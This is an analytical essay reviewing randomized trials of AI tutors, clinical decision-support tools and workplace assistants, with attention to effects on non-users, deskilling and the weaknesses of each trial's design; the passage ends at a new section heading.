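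In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomized within each group. Fifteen instructors got the assistant, which ran on GPT-4o and used course materials they had chosen. The trial covered 2,379 students. Final grades were 0.29 SD lower in classes with the assistant, and 0.37 SD lower when Liu and colleagues compared only sections of the same course. In the same-course comparison, recorded participation on the course website, including discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, was 0.90 SD lower with the assistant. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college.

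These effects are large, but the grade estimate is imprecise. Liu and colleagues report the 0.29 with P < 0.10, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in ten, whereas the usual standard is one in twenty. If the P value lies between those two thresholds, as this notation normally implies, a 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of roughly 0.6 SD to about zero. Only 30 instructors entered the lottery, so the trial is less informative than the number of students suggests. The abstract of another version of the paper, Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), gives only the 0.37.

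Bartanen (2026), an education professor, notes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that, according to the trial's own paper, only about 15% of the students with access to the assistant ever opened it, and about 40% of those did so in just one session. In most courses, the assistant was almost never used. Bartanen argues that one could reasonably dismiss the results for this reason alone.

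Arithmetic supports his suspicion. If the assistant harmed only the 15% of students who opened it, each would have to have lost about 2.5 SD to lower the class average by 0.37 SD. A loss of that size would move an average student into the bottom 1% of the class. For participation, the loss would have to be 6 SD. So either most of the harm fell on students who never opened the assistant, or most of the gap has some other cause.

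*Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a blog post hostile to AI in classrooms, reports that grades dipped among students who never used the assistant. If the assistant caused the dip, this would be the closest any of the four trials came to measuring harm to non-users.

The students who chose not to use the assistant may differ from the students in the control classes, but this biases the comparison little because so few students used it. If the students who opened the assistant would have scored 0.5 SD below their classmates anyway, the non-users, who made up 85% of the class, would have scored only 0.075 SD above the average of a whole control class. Students with better high-school grades tended to use the assistant less, so this bias would slightly hide a loss among non-users rather than create one.

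A more serious problem is that the outcomes depend on the instructors, who award the final grades and decide how many quizzes and discussions to put on the course website. If the lottery gave the assistant to a few strict markers, or to a few instructors who prefer paper, grades or recorded participation would be lower for everyone in their classes. Comparing instructors within the same course reduces this problem but can't remove it with only 15 instructors in each group. A common exam, marked by someone who didn't know which classes had the assistant, would have helped a great deal.

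UMass Amherst describes a smaller study that held more of the teaching constant. Two sections of an economics course, with 29 and 28 students, had the same lectures, assignments and exams, but only one section could use AI. Exam scores showed no measurable difference between the sections. This is weak evidence because each condition had only one section.

If the Maryland loss is real, it still might not be a spillover from other people's access, since every student in a treated class also had access and probably knew it. The blog post suggests that the assistant made AI use seem expected or permissible, which may have led some students to use other chatbots. Instructors may also have run their courses differently because they could rely on the assistant. Another possibility is that users spoke up less. In a survey, they were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking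 their instructor fewer questions and sending fewer emails. But users made up only 15% of the class, so it is hard to see how this could explain a loss of a third of a standard deviation among everyone else.

A randomized saturation design, with half the students in some sections getting the assistant, would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Gains in Tennessee and Sierra Leone

Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest trial of AI tutoring in public schools. It took place in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. They randomly assigned grades within each school. Pupils who had fallen behind in maths already attended short daily remedial sessions. In 28 grades, they spent these sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. Khanmigo answers with hints and questions rather than solutions.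 In the other 25 grades, the sessions continued as before.

On the district's regular maths test, pupils in the treated grades gained an extra 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. That is about 0.06 SD over a school year, or 0.08 SD in the second year, when pupils practised more. The result is borderline statistically significant, with a P value of 0.039 by one standard method and 0.051 by another that allows more for the small number of groups.

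Khanmigo may have contributed little to the gain. The treated pupils did about 30 minutes of extra Khan Academy practice a week, and their gain per hour of practice was close to what other research had found for Khan Academy without AI. Although 96% of the treated pupils with usable records tried Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers to the tutor's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk", and only about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

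In 14 of the 18 schools, the control grades also used maths programs such as IXL or Zearn in at least some sessions, though none of these programs had a conversational AI tutor. The trial therefore comes closer to comparing two kinds of practice software than to comparing AI with no AI. It also provides little evidence about the harms of heavy AI use, because hardly any pupils were heavy users.

The two-year span allows a rough look at slower effects. The lottery fixed which grades had the program, so pupils moved in and out of it as they grew older. Those who had it only in the first year improved slightly more in the second year than pupils who never had it, by 0.058 SD with a standard error of 0.064, so there is no sign that losing access set them back. Pupils who were new to the program in the second year gained 0.219 SD, while those in their second year of it gained 0.093 SD. Oreopoulos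 and Low treat this difference as exploratory because it rests on a small group who were still behind after a year. They mention selection, chance and diminishing returns to a familiar website as possible causes, though the difference might also be read as an early warning of dependence.

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the largest gain of the four trials, from the shortest intervention whose length is known. The trial included 1,763 students in 48 classes at 12 schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Half the classes, chosen by lottery, spent about half of their maths lessons with Gemini, Google's chatbot, in a mode that guides students towards an answer. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher opened the lesson and led a discussion afterwards. After nine weeks, students in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher than the others (95% confidence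 interval 0.027 to 0.488). About 69% of the students in the Gemini classes had received at least 12 hours with the assistant.

Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance, and an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing who was in which arm. The estimates imply that the effect differed by grade, with a gain of about 0.35 SD in the 32 grade 8 classes and a loss of about 0.08 SD in the 16 grade 7 classes, though with so few classes the loss may well be due to chance. Students who started out stronger in maths also gained more.

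On 18 November, six weeks into the trial, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for everyone, so the estimate of 0.258 mixes the two models' effects. The chat records help a little to separate these effects. Conversations in which students mainly wanted the answer made up 25% of messages in the first week, but only 3% in the week before the update, so students had apparently learned to work with the assistant before the new model arrived.

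### Could spillovers have widened the gap?

In Sierra Leone and Tennessee, the treated and control groups shared a school, so some effects could have spread between them. Both research teams, Google & Fab AI in Sierra Leone and Oreopoulos and Low in Tennessee, expect any such spillover to push their estimates towards zero.

The trial understates the assistant's benefit if control pupils pick up some of it, and overstates it if the control classes are harmed. Let T be the change in the treated classes, compared with how they would have done in a school without AI, and let C be the same for the control classes. The trial measures T − C. If T is 0.20 SD and the control classes gain 0.06 SD from having AI in neighbouring classes, the measured difference is 0.14 SD. If they lose 0.06 SD, it is 0.26 SD. These numbers are invented, though the last happens to match the published result.

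The Sierra Leone trial could have harmed learning in control classes in several ways. Many teachers taught classes in both arms, and having to write prompts and questions in advance for each Gemini lesson may have left them less time to prepare their other lessons. Control pupils knew that other classes were using Gemini, and one teacher described telling them to wait patiently for a later phase. Disappointed pupils may try less hard. Google also limited Gemini to students aged 13 or over, and planned to move younger children into other maths classrooms while their classmates used it. If any of them went to control classes, those classes had extra pupils during those lessons.

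Other details, however, suggest that the control pupils also got help, which would have narrowed the gap. All the teachers had the same training, and some came to rely on Gemini for preparing lessons, so its ideas may have reached the control classes too. One control-class teacher reported constantly consulting the colleague who taught the Gemini class. According to the same code book, a control-class teacher organised extra lessons outside normal hours so that pupils could keep up.

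Google & Fab AI posted a monitor at each school to guard against spillovers. The monitors recorded only two incidents, in both of which a control student sat in on part of a Gemini lesson. But they mostly stayed outside the classrooms, and they were watching for the spread of Gemini, its methods or its content into control classes. Teachers in the two arms also consulted each other, but this emerged only in focus groups afterwards. The monitors would have been even less likely to notice if a tired teacher had prepared a worse lesson.

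The control classes' own scores are a better place to look for harm. They rose by only 0.007 SD between the two tests. Google & Fab AI equate the 0.258 gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress in poorer countries, which implies a gain of about 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a normal year and perhaps 0.04 or 0.05 SD in nine weeks. The control classes therefore learned slightly less than might be expected, but with a standard error of 0.091, this fits an ordinary term just as well as one in which they lost 0.1 SD. Harm to the control classes would have to be very large to explain the whole 0.258, and the focus groups gave no sign of that. But the evidence does not show that spillovers could only have narrowed the gap.

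Tennessee offers a more direct test, because the lottery also decided whether one or two of a school's three grades got the program. Oreopoulos and Low could therefore compare control pupils in schools with different shares of treated grades. Going from no treated grades to all of them is associated with a drop of 3.6 percentile ranks for control pupils, with a standard error of 3.1.

The present evidence is too weak to conclude from this estimate that the program harmed pupils. Taken at face value, the estimate means that control pupils in a school with half its grades treated would have lost 1.8 ranks. Treated pupils were 1.3 ranks ahead of them, so they would have ended up half a rank worse off than without the program, which would overturn the trial's main result. But the standard error is so large that the drop could easily be chance, and pupils in different grades rarely share maths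 lessons or, in most of these schools, a remedial maths teacher. Oreopoulos and Low correctly report that they found no evidence of benefits to control pupils, and they warn that the test is weak, though it is equally weak at ruling out harm.

Oreopoulos and Low may already have the data for a better test. The pupils most exposed to spillovers are probably those in the treated grades who weren't in the remedial sessions but share ordinary lessons with pupils who were. The district tests them too, and they used these scores to put the results on a common scale. Comparing these classmates across treated and control grades would measure an effect on non-users with little extra work. The effect would probably be small here, given how little pupils used Khanmigo, but many school trials could make the same comparison.

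### Why the results differ

The four trials range from a clear loss to a clear gain, and they differ in nearly everything that might matter.

| Trial | What the assistant did by default | What it replaced | Who ran the sessions | How researchers measured learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, ordinary chatbot | Gave answers | Unaided practice | Researchers' practice sessions | Exam without AI | 17% lower |
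| Turkey, guarded tutor | Gave hints | Unaided practice | Researchers' practice sessions | Exam without AI | About the same |
| Maryland | Gave answers | Unclear | Nobody, as use was optional | Instructors' own grades | 0.29 to 0.37 SD lower |
| Tennessee | Gave hints | Other remedial work, often with software | Teachers, in compulsory sessions | District test | 0.06 to 0.08 SD higher per year |
| Sierra Leone | Asked guiding questions | Half of ordinary maths lessons | Teachers, with technical help | Outside firm's test | 0.258 SD higher |

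The most popular explanation is the design of the assistant, and the table seems to fit it, since both assistants that gave answers were associated with losses. In Maryland, instructors could switch to a mode that guided students towards the answer, but only two had it on at the end of term. About 74% of students' requests there were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own attempts. In Sierra Leone, Gemini gave a direct solution in only about 2% of its messages.

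However, only the Turkish trial compared the two designs on similar students. The other three trials differ in country, students' ages and tests as well as in design. The Maryland result is also poor evidence against answer-giving assistants if hardly anyone used the one offered.

Supervision explains how much students used the assistants better than it explains how much they learned. In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around the assistant, and most students spent many hours with it. In Tennessee, pupils had to practise but didn't have to talk to the tutor, and they mostly practised without talking to it. Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically from January 2026, with no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote to the tutor. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials in American elementary schools in which nearly half the children working on their own never used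 an AI reading tutor, even though time was set aside for it. Adding a human helper increased use by a few minutes a week, but Oreopoulos and Low note that it did not raise achievement.

An assistant's effect also depends on what it replaced. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in rural areas, so an hour with Gemini may have replaced a fairly weak hour of teaching. In Tennessee, the assistant often replaced another maths program, which left less room for improvement. The same assistant could do harm in a university seminar if students used it instead of arguing with each other.

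Harm to non-users probably depends even more on what the assistant displaces. In the earlier homework example, everybody lost because pupils stopped talking to each other. The Sierra Leonean lessons had conversation built in, with students working in pairs and then discussing the topic as a class, so a good result there doesn't show that students would be fine if each had a private chatbot at home.

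Finally, a trial's result can depend on how it measures learning. The Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot scored much higher than the control group when they had AI and lower when they didn't, so only a test without AI is much use for measuring deskilling. Maryland's final grades presumably mix supervised exams with work done at home, where students in both arms could use any chatbot they liked. If AI-written homework raises marks without teaching anything, the grades could hide a loss of skill, or make a class that uses less AI look as if it had learned less.

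### Four hundred Dominican schools

A much bigger trial is under way in the Dominican Republic. Its registered plan, *The Impacts of AI Tools for Instruction on Learning* (Biehl, 2026), assigns 400 public secondary schools, with 426 teachers and 12,780 students, to one of three AI platforms for maths teaching or to a control group. About 100 teachers get each platform, with training and support, and the other 126 teach as usual. The intervention was due to run from February to June 2026, and the trial ends in January 2027.

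This design avoids some of the problems in Tennessee and Sierra Leone. The control pupils are in different schools, so a teacher can't neglect them to run an AI lesson, and they are less likely to feel passed over. Because similar schools use three different platforms, the researchers can also compare platform designs in the same country and with the same tests. When they pool the platforms, they expect to be able to detect an effect of 0.13 SD on test scores, about half the gain in Sierra Leone.

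The plan is less suited to detecting harm. Four months is a short time for deskilling to appear. The main outcome is students' scores on an end-of-year test, and most of the others concern teachers, including their platform use, time use and job satisfaction. The registration lists no outcome for students whose teachers didn't get a platform.

Some of the treated schools probably have students who don't use the AI. Where a school has more than one maths teacher, the researchers choose by lottery who takes part, so the students of the other teachers are a random group of non-users in a school that has AI. The control schools show how these students would have done without AI in their school. The registered numbers work out at 30 students for each participating teacher, which leaves no room for the non-users in the planned sample. If the researchers gave them the same end-of-year test, the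 trial could measure spillovers between classes as well as the effect on users.

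## Trials in clinics

When a clinician uses an AI assistant, it usually helps or harms the patient most, though the patient may never see it. Trials in clinics therefore routinely measure effects on people other than the user, which the school trials seldom did. The clinic trials provide less evidence about how one clinician's assistant affects colleagues, or how well clinicians who have used an assistant would manage without it.

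The two largest studies took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide most of the care there. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the record system. Whenever an officer finished a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or prescription, the model checked what had been entered so far and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Officers had to acknowledge a red alert but could ignore its advice.

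### No clear change in treatment failure

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, with AI Consult on for 52 and off for 51. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Callers who didn't know which officers had AI Consult phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors, who also didn't know which officers had AI Consult, judged each reported case.

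Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI arm and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control arm. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the arms were unevenly spread across clinics. Officers with AI saw 329 of the 353 patients at one clinic and 90 of 675 at another, so the raw figures partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted estimate amounts to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more, so a modest benefit is possible but not established.

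The officers' notes did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating with AI were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (interval 1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 times as high for the completeness of the notes (1.24 to 2.27).

Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths to the assistant, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The reviewers also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%.

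### Fewer errors, similar outcomes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same assistant, had more impressive results. It covered 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025, when a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic had AI Consult. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote it. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. From March, when Penda began actively coaching clinicians to use the tool, those with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

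Patients in the AI group didn't measurably benefit. In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were no better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than 60% of patients didn't respond to the calls.

These results are compatible because most of the errors that raters find do not make a patient noticeably worse within a week or two. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevents about one treatment error in every 14 visits, or 72 per 1,000. Since this is a 13% reduction, it implies that raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, yet very few patients reported being no better. If one in 20 of the prevented errors would have led to treatment failure, AI would prevent fewer than 4 failures per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from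 20 failures per 1,000 to 10, and detecting smaller effects on rare outcomes takes a much larger trial.

Some errors also cause harm later or to other people. An unnecessary antibiotic may not hurt the patient who takes it, but it contributes to drug resistance, which can harm people who never visited the clinic. Neither study measured this harm. Patients may even prefer the wrong treatment. In Korom and colleagues' data, 7.9% of patients who got inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones.

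Another explanation for the fall in errors is that the assistant improved the notes more than the care. The raters saw only the records, and by the end of the study clinicians with AI wrote longer ones, with a median of about 600 characters against 490 for those without it. A clinician who checked for a symptom but didn't write it down could look careless. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error at all. Better care and better notes probably both contributed, but the ratings can't show how much each did.

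### Colleagues in the same clinic

Both studies randomized clinicians rather than clinics, so clinicians with and without AI worked in the same buildings. Agweyu and colleagues rejected randomizing patients because a clinician who had AI for one patient and not for the next would apply what they had learned from the tool to both. Randomizing clinics would have left only eight clinics in each arm, and clinics differ in the patients they serve. Randomizing clinicians was a reasonable compromise, but spillovers between colleagues were still possible.

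Like the researchers in Sierra Leone and Tennessee, Agweyu and colleagues expect these spillovers to shrink the measured effect, which is correct if good habits spread. One clinician in the earlier study reported that the improvement in notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Officers also hand patients over at shift changes, so an officer without AI may inherit a diagnosis made with it. The trial excluded 306 consultations in which officers from both arms saw the patient, but a patient could still return another day and see someone from the other arm. A software error also briefly gave some control officers access to the AI, which affected 45 consultations.

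The earlier study has some evidence that habits didn't spread far. For clinicians without access to AI Consult, the tool ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown them. The share of their visits in which the first check was red stayed at 45–50% throughout.

As in the school trials, spillovers that harm the control group would make the assistant look better than it is. Suppose that in a clinic with no AI, officers make treatment errors in 50 of every 100 visits, and that an officer's own access prevents 6 of them. Half the officers then get the assistant. (These numbers are invented.)

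| What happens in the clinic | Errors with AI | Errors without AI | Measured benefit | True benefit to AI users' patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 44 | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| Colleagues copy good habits | 44 | 48 | 4 | 6 |
| Colleagues rush to make up for slower AI consultations | 44 | 52 | 8 | 6 |
| Everyone discusses fewer cases | 47 | 53 | 6 | 3 |

Rushing is plausible in the earlier study, where the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without, but less so in the trial, where the median was 11 minutes in both arms. The loss of discussion would be harder to notice. One clinician wrote that AI Consult "acts like a consultant in the room", so clinicians who use it may have less reason to ask a colleague. In the table's last row, the clinic as a whole makes the same number of errors as before AI, yet the trial reports a benefit of 6.

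Detecting such a loss would require a randomized saturation design that includes clinics with no AI. With only 16 clinics, Penda would get very imprecise estimates, so a national health service would be better suited to run this experiment.

Many control officers had probably used AI Consult quite recently, which also complicates the results. The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier rollout ended, in nearly all the same clinics, and Penda had offered an older version of the assistant since February 2024. Compared with never having had AI, the trial would understate the assistant's benefit if past use had taught the control officers something, and overstate it if past use had weakened their skills.

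### Finding polyps without help

The best-known evidence that clinicians may lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI here is an image-recognition program that marks possible polyps on the screen, not an assistant built on a language model. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021. From then on, the centres used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

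Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the program was introduced with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% (226 of 795) of the earlier procedures and 22.4% (145 of 648) of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

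The study did not randomize doctors' exposure to AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

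The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. When the program was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which is still below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Deskilling would have to be large enough to cancel the program's whole benefit to explain this, whereas a change in patients would lower both figures. (The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be chance.)

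Budzyń and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same numbers, which is that trials of these programs may overstate their benefit. In many trials, doctors use AI for some patients and not for others. If using it makes them less attentive when it is off, the control patients get worse care than they would have had before AI. Randomizing doctors, as Penda did, prevents this spillover within a doctor's own work during the trial.

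The study prompted several letters to the journal. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, and that this is safe as long as they can still cope when the AI fails. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate a hypothesis, not to be conclusive, and called for rigorous trials.

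A later Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It found no lasting drop in the share of colonoscopies in which doctors detected a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
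|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before, but this is only mildly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends down to roughly 23%, which would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had an extra year and a half of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from that of time.

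Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may be a lapse in attention that fades once the AI is gone. AI might also help people who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those trained without it, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

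There still seems to be no randomized evidence on whether using AI erodes doctors' skills. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases up to August 2026 and relies on the Polish study alone for this question. Randomized trials have instead tested whether doctors trust AI too much while using it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes one in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Those who received deliberately flawed advice reasoned worse than those who received sound advice, even though all had taken a 20-hour course in using AI. The trial didn't test how well either group reasoned afterwards without AI.

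### Taking the assistant away again

Neither Penda study tested how clinicians worked without AI Consult after they had used it. The nearest measure is the share of visits in which the first check was red, since the clinician had not yet seen any alerts in that visit. In the earlier study, this share fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign of learning. But the tool was still on, so clinicians could expect alerts, and Penda was showing them how their unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. They may have learned to practise better medicine, or to write notes that were less likely to trigger a red alert.

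Penda may already have the data for a first test of how losing access to AI Consult affects officers. Both the rollout and the trial assigned the tool at random. If many of the same officers took part in both, and the trial's assignment did not depend on the rollout's, then the control officers who had just spent up to 11 weeks with the tool were a random subset of the trial's control group. Comparing their notes and treatment failures with those of the other control officers would be a small randomized test. With perhaps 25 officers in each group, it could detect only a large effect, and 11 weeks is a short time in which to lose a skill.

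A purpose-built trial would add a withdrawal phase. Researchers would measure everyone's unaided performance, give the assistant to a random half of the clinics for, say, a year, and then switch it off. Suppose clinicians in both groups start at 50 errors per 100 visits and the control group stays there. If the former users also make 50 errors after the switch-off, their unaided skill hasn't changed. If they make 47, they learned something from the tool, and if they make 55, they have become worse than they would have been without AI. Without control clinics, a change in patients or workload could produce the same pattern, as it may have done in Poland.

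The withdrawal should last long enough to show whether clinicians have lost skill or only changed their habits. If errors rise from 50 to 55 in the first week and return to 50 by the sixth, clinicians had probably stopped checking for things the software used to catch. If errors are still at 55 after several months, clinicians may have lost skill, which is more serious.

Whole clinics should lose the assistant together, since an officer who loses it alone can ask a colleague who still has it. Raters should also judge something other than notes, because former users may have kept the habit of writing more. They could judge, for example, how clinicians treat actors trained to present the same symptoms in every clinic. Staff who know the date of the switch-off may take extra care that day, so the test might miss the harm of an unexpected outage. Silent logging, which Penda has already used,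 would let supervisors step in when the software detects a dangerous mistake, though such a test also raises questions about patients' consent.

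## Trials in firms and workplaces

Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms tried out Copilot, an assistant that works inside Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. Each firm picked the workers who would take part, 7,137 in all, and a lottery gave half of them Copilot for six months. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, used activity logs to compare how the two halves spent their time. (Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft.)

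Before the trial, participants spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours (95% confidence interval roughly 0.9 to 1.7). Many people with access seldom used it, and Dillon and colleagues estimate that regular users, who opened it in at least half the weeks, saved 3.6 hours. People used Copilot most in meetings, but time in video meetings rose by only about 5 minutes a week from a base of 5.2 hours (95% confidence interval from no change to about 10 minutes more).

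One possible explanation is that Copilot makes meetings more useful, so people hold more of them and use up the time they save. Another is that a worker can change how she handles her own inbox but not how her team meets. Dillon and colleagues favour the second, because workers with Copilot didn't move to noticeably different kinds of meeting. They were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which anyone can do alone. But the average may hide larger changes within firms. Across the 56 firms from the experiment covered in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), significant falls in meeting time among workers with Copilot were as common as significant rises.

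### Why half a team is not enough

Suppose a team of eight meets for an hour every Monday to hear what everyone is doing. They could cancel the meeting if all eight had an assistant that summarized their work. But if a trial gives the assistant to only four of them, the meeting goes ahead, and the trial finds no effect on meeting time.

Now suppose the team cancels the meeting anyway, because four good summaries are enough. All eight people save the hour, including the four without the assistant, and the trial still finds no effect. Dillon and colleagues compare workers only with others at the same firm, so their comparison cannot detect a change that reaches the whole firm. It would also miss harm that reached everyone, such as managers no longer training recruits, as in the school where everybody loses.

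In practice, far fewer than half of the people around each participant had Copilot. Microsoft was selling each firm at most 300 licences, a small fraction of its office staff, and the median participant had one close colleague with access. Dillon and colleagues split the participants by whether more or less than 11.9% of their close colleagues had Copilot. Access saved 1.4 hours of email a week in the higher group and 1.2 in the lower group, and meeting time didn't clearly change in either. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. But even in the higher group, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, so the comparison is weak evidence about a firm where everyone has it.

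These comparisons measure Copilot's effect on the people who got it. Researchers could also use the lottery to test Copilot's effect on their close colleagues. Among workers with four close colleagues in the trial, for example, the number of those colleagues who got Copilot was random. But the logs record activity, not content, so a colleague who received vaguer emails, or who learned less because people stopped bringing her questions, could look unaffected.

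The experiment also gives a reason to randomize firms. Workers with access used Copilot in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. The firm a person worked for explained about 26% of the variation in use, while the person's earlier working habits explained about 12%. Something about how firms introduce an assistant, such as training or management, seems to matter a good deal. Randomizing access among workers in the same firm can't vary this.

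### Startups with the same tools and different lessons

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) randomized 515 startups in an online accelerator, a programme that trains and advises young companies, but did not randomize their access to AI. Every startup got credits for AI services, access to leading models and technical training, according to Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*. The groups differed in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. In it, 255 startups studied how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, while the other 260 studied general entrepreneurship, according to Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. In one of the AI cases, a single product manager kept releasing features without an engineering team.

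In *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, the treated startups found 44% more uses for AI than the control startups (an average of 8.8 against 6.1, according to Nielsen). They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside capital, or about $220,000 less, while their demand for labour didn't change.

The abstract gives these figures without confidence intervals, and some seem less certain than others. The effect on customers is 11 percentage points. With about 250 firms in each arm, the margin of error is roughly 8 points either way before adjusting for the firms' baseline characteristics, so some benefit is likely.

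The revenue figure is a less reliable guide to the typical startup, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. Suppose ten control startups earn $1,000 each, while nine treated startups earn $1,000 each and a tenth earns $10,000. Average revenue is 1.9 times as high in the treated group, but nine of its ten firms gained nothing. The actual gains may have been more widespread, but a result that depends heavily on a couple of dozen firms could easily differ in another trial.

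The fall in demand for capital may have little to do with AI. The trial measured how much investment founders expected to need, and one of the case studies described a company that put off raising money because it sold its service from the first day. Founders who had heard that story might ask for less money whatever they did with AI. The count of AI uses came from founders' weekly reports, although *The Mapping Problem* (thinkingaides) reports that two people independently checked each entry and removed duplicates.

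Researchers call this an encouragement design because the lottery determines who receives information or training that increases AI use, not who has access to AI. Researchers can sometimes use such a trial to estimate the effect of AI use itself. Buteau estimates that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This estimate assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by adding uses of AI. If they also taught founders to test three prototypes at once or to start selling sooner, the 26% includes some of the effect of ordinary business advice.

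Since both arms had AI, the trial can't show how startups would do without it. It does suggest that access is only a small part of adopting AI. If much of the benefit comes from reorganizing around AI, much of the harm may too, and a trial that only provides licences could miss both. Separating the effects of access from those of reorganization would take at least three arms: no AI, AI alone, and AI plus the case studies.

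Some experiments vary a firm's access, but they are rarer. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business mentor and the rest a standard business guide, and detected no average effect on revenue and profits. *AI Agents and Entrepreneurial Performance* registers a trial that randomly assigns each of 150 founder teams limited or unlimited use of AI agents. Trials in larger companies tend to vary the guidance instead. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, gave 388 employees of a big retailer the same AI tool and changed only the structure around its use.

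### Losses outside the firm

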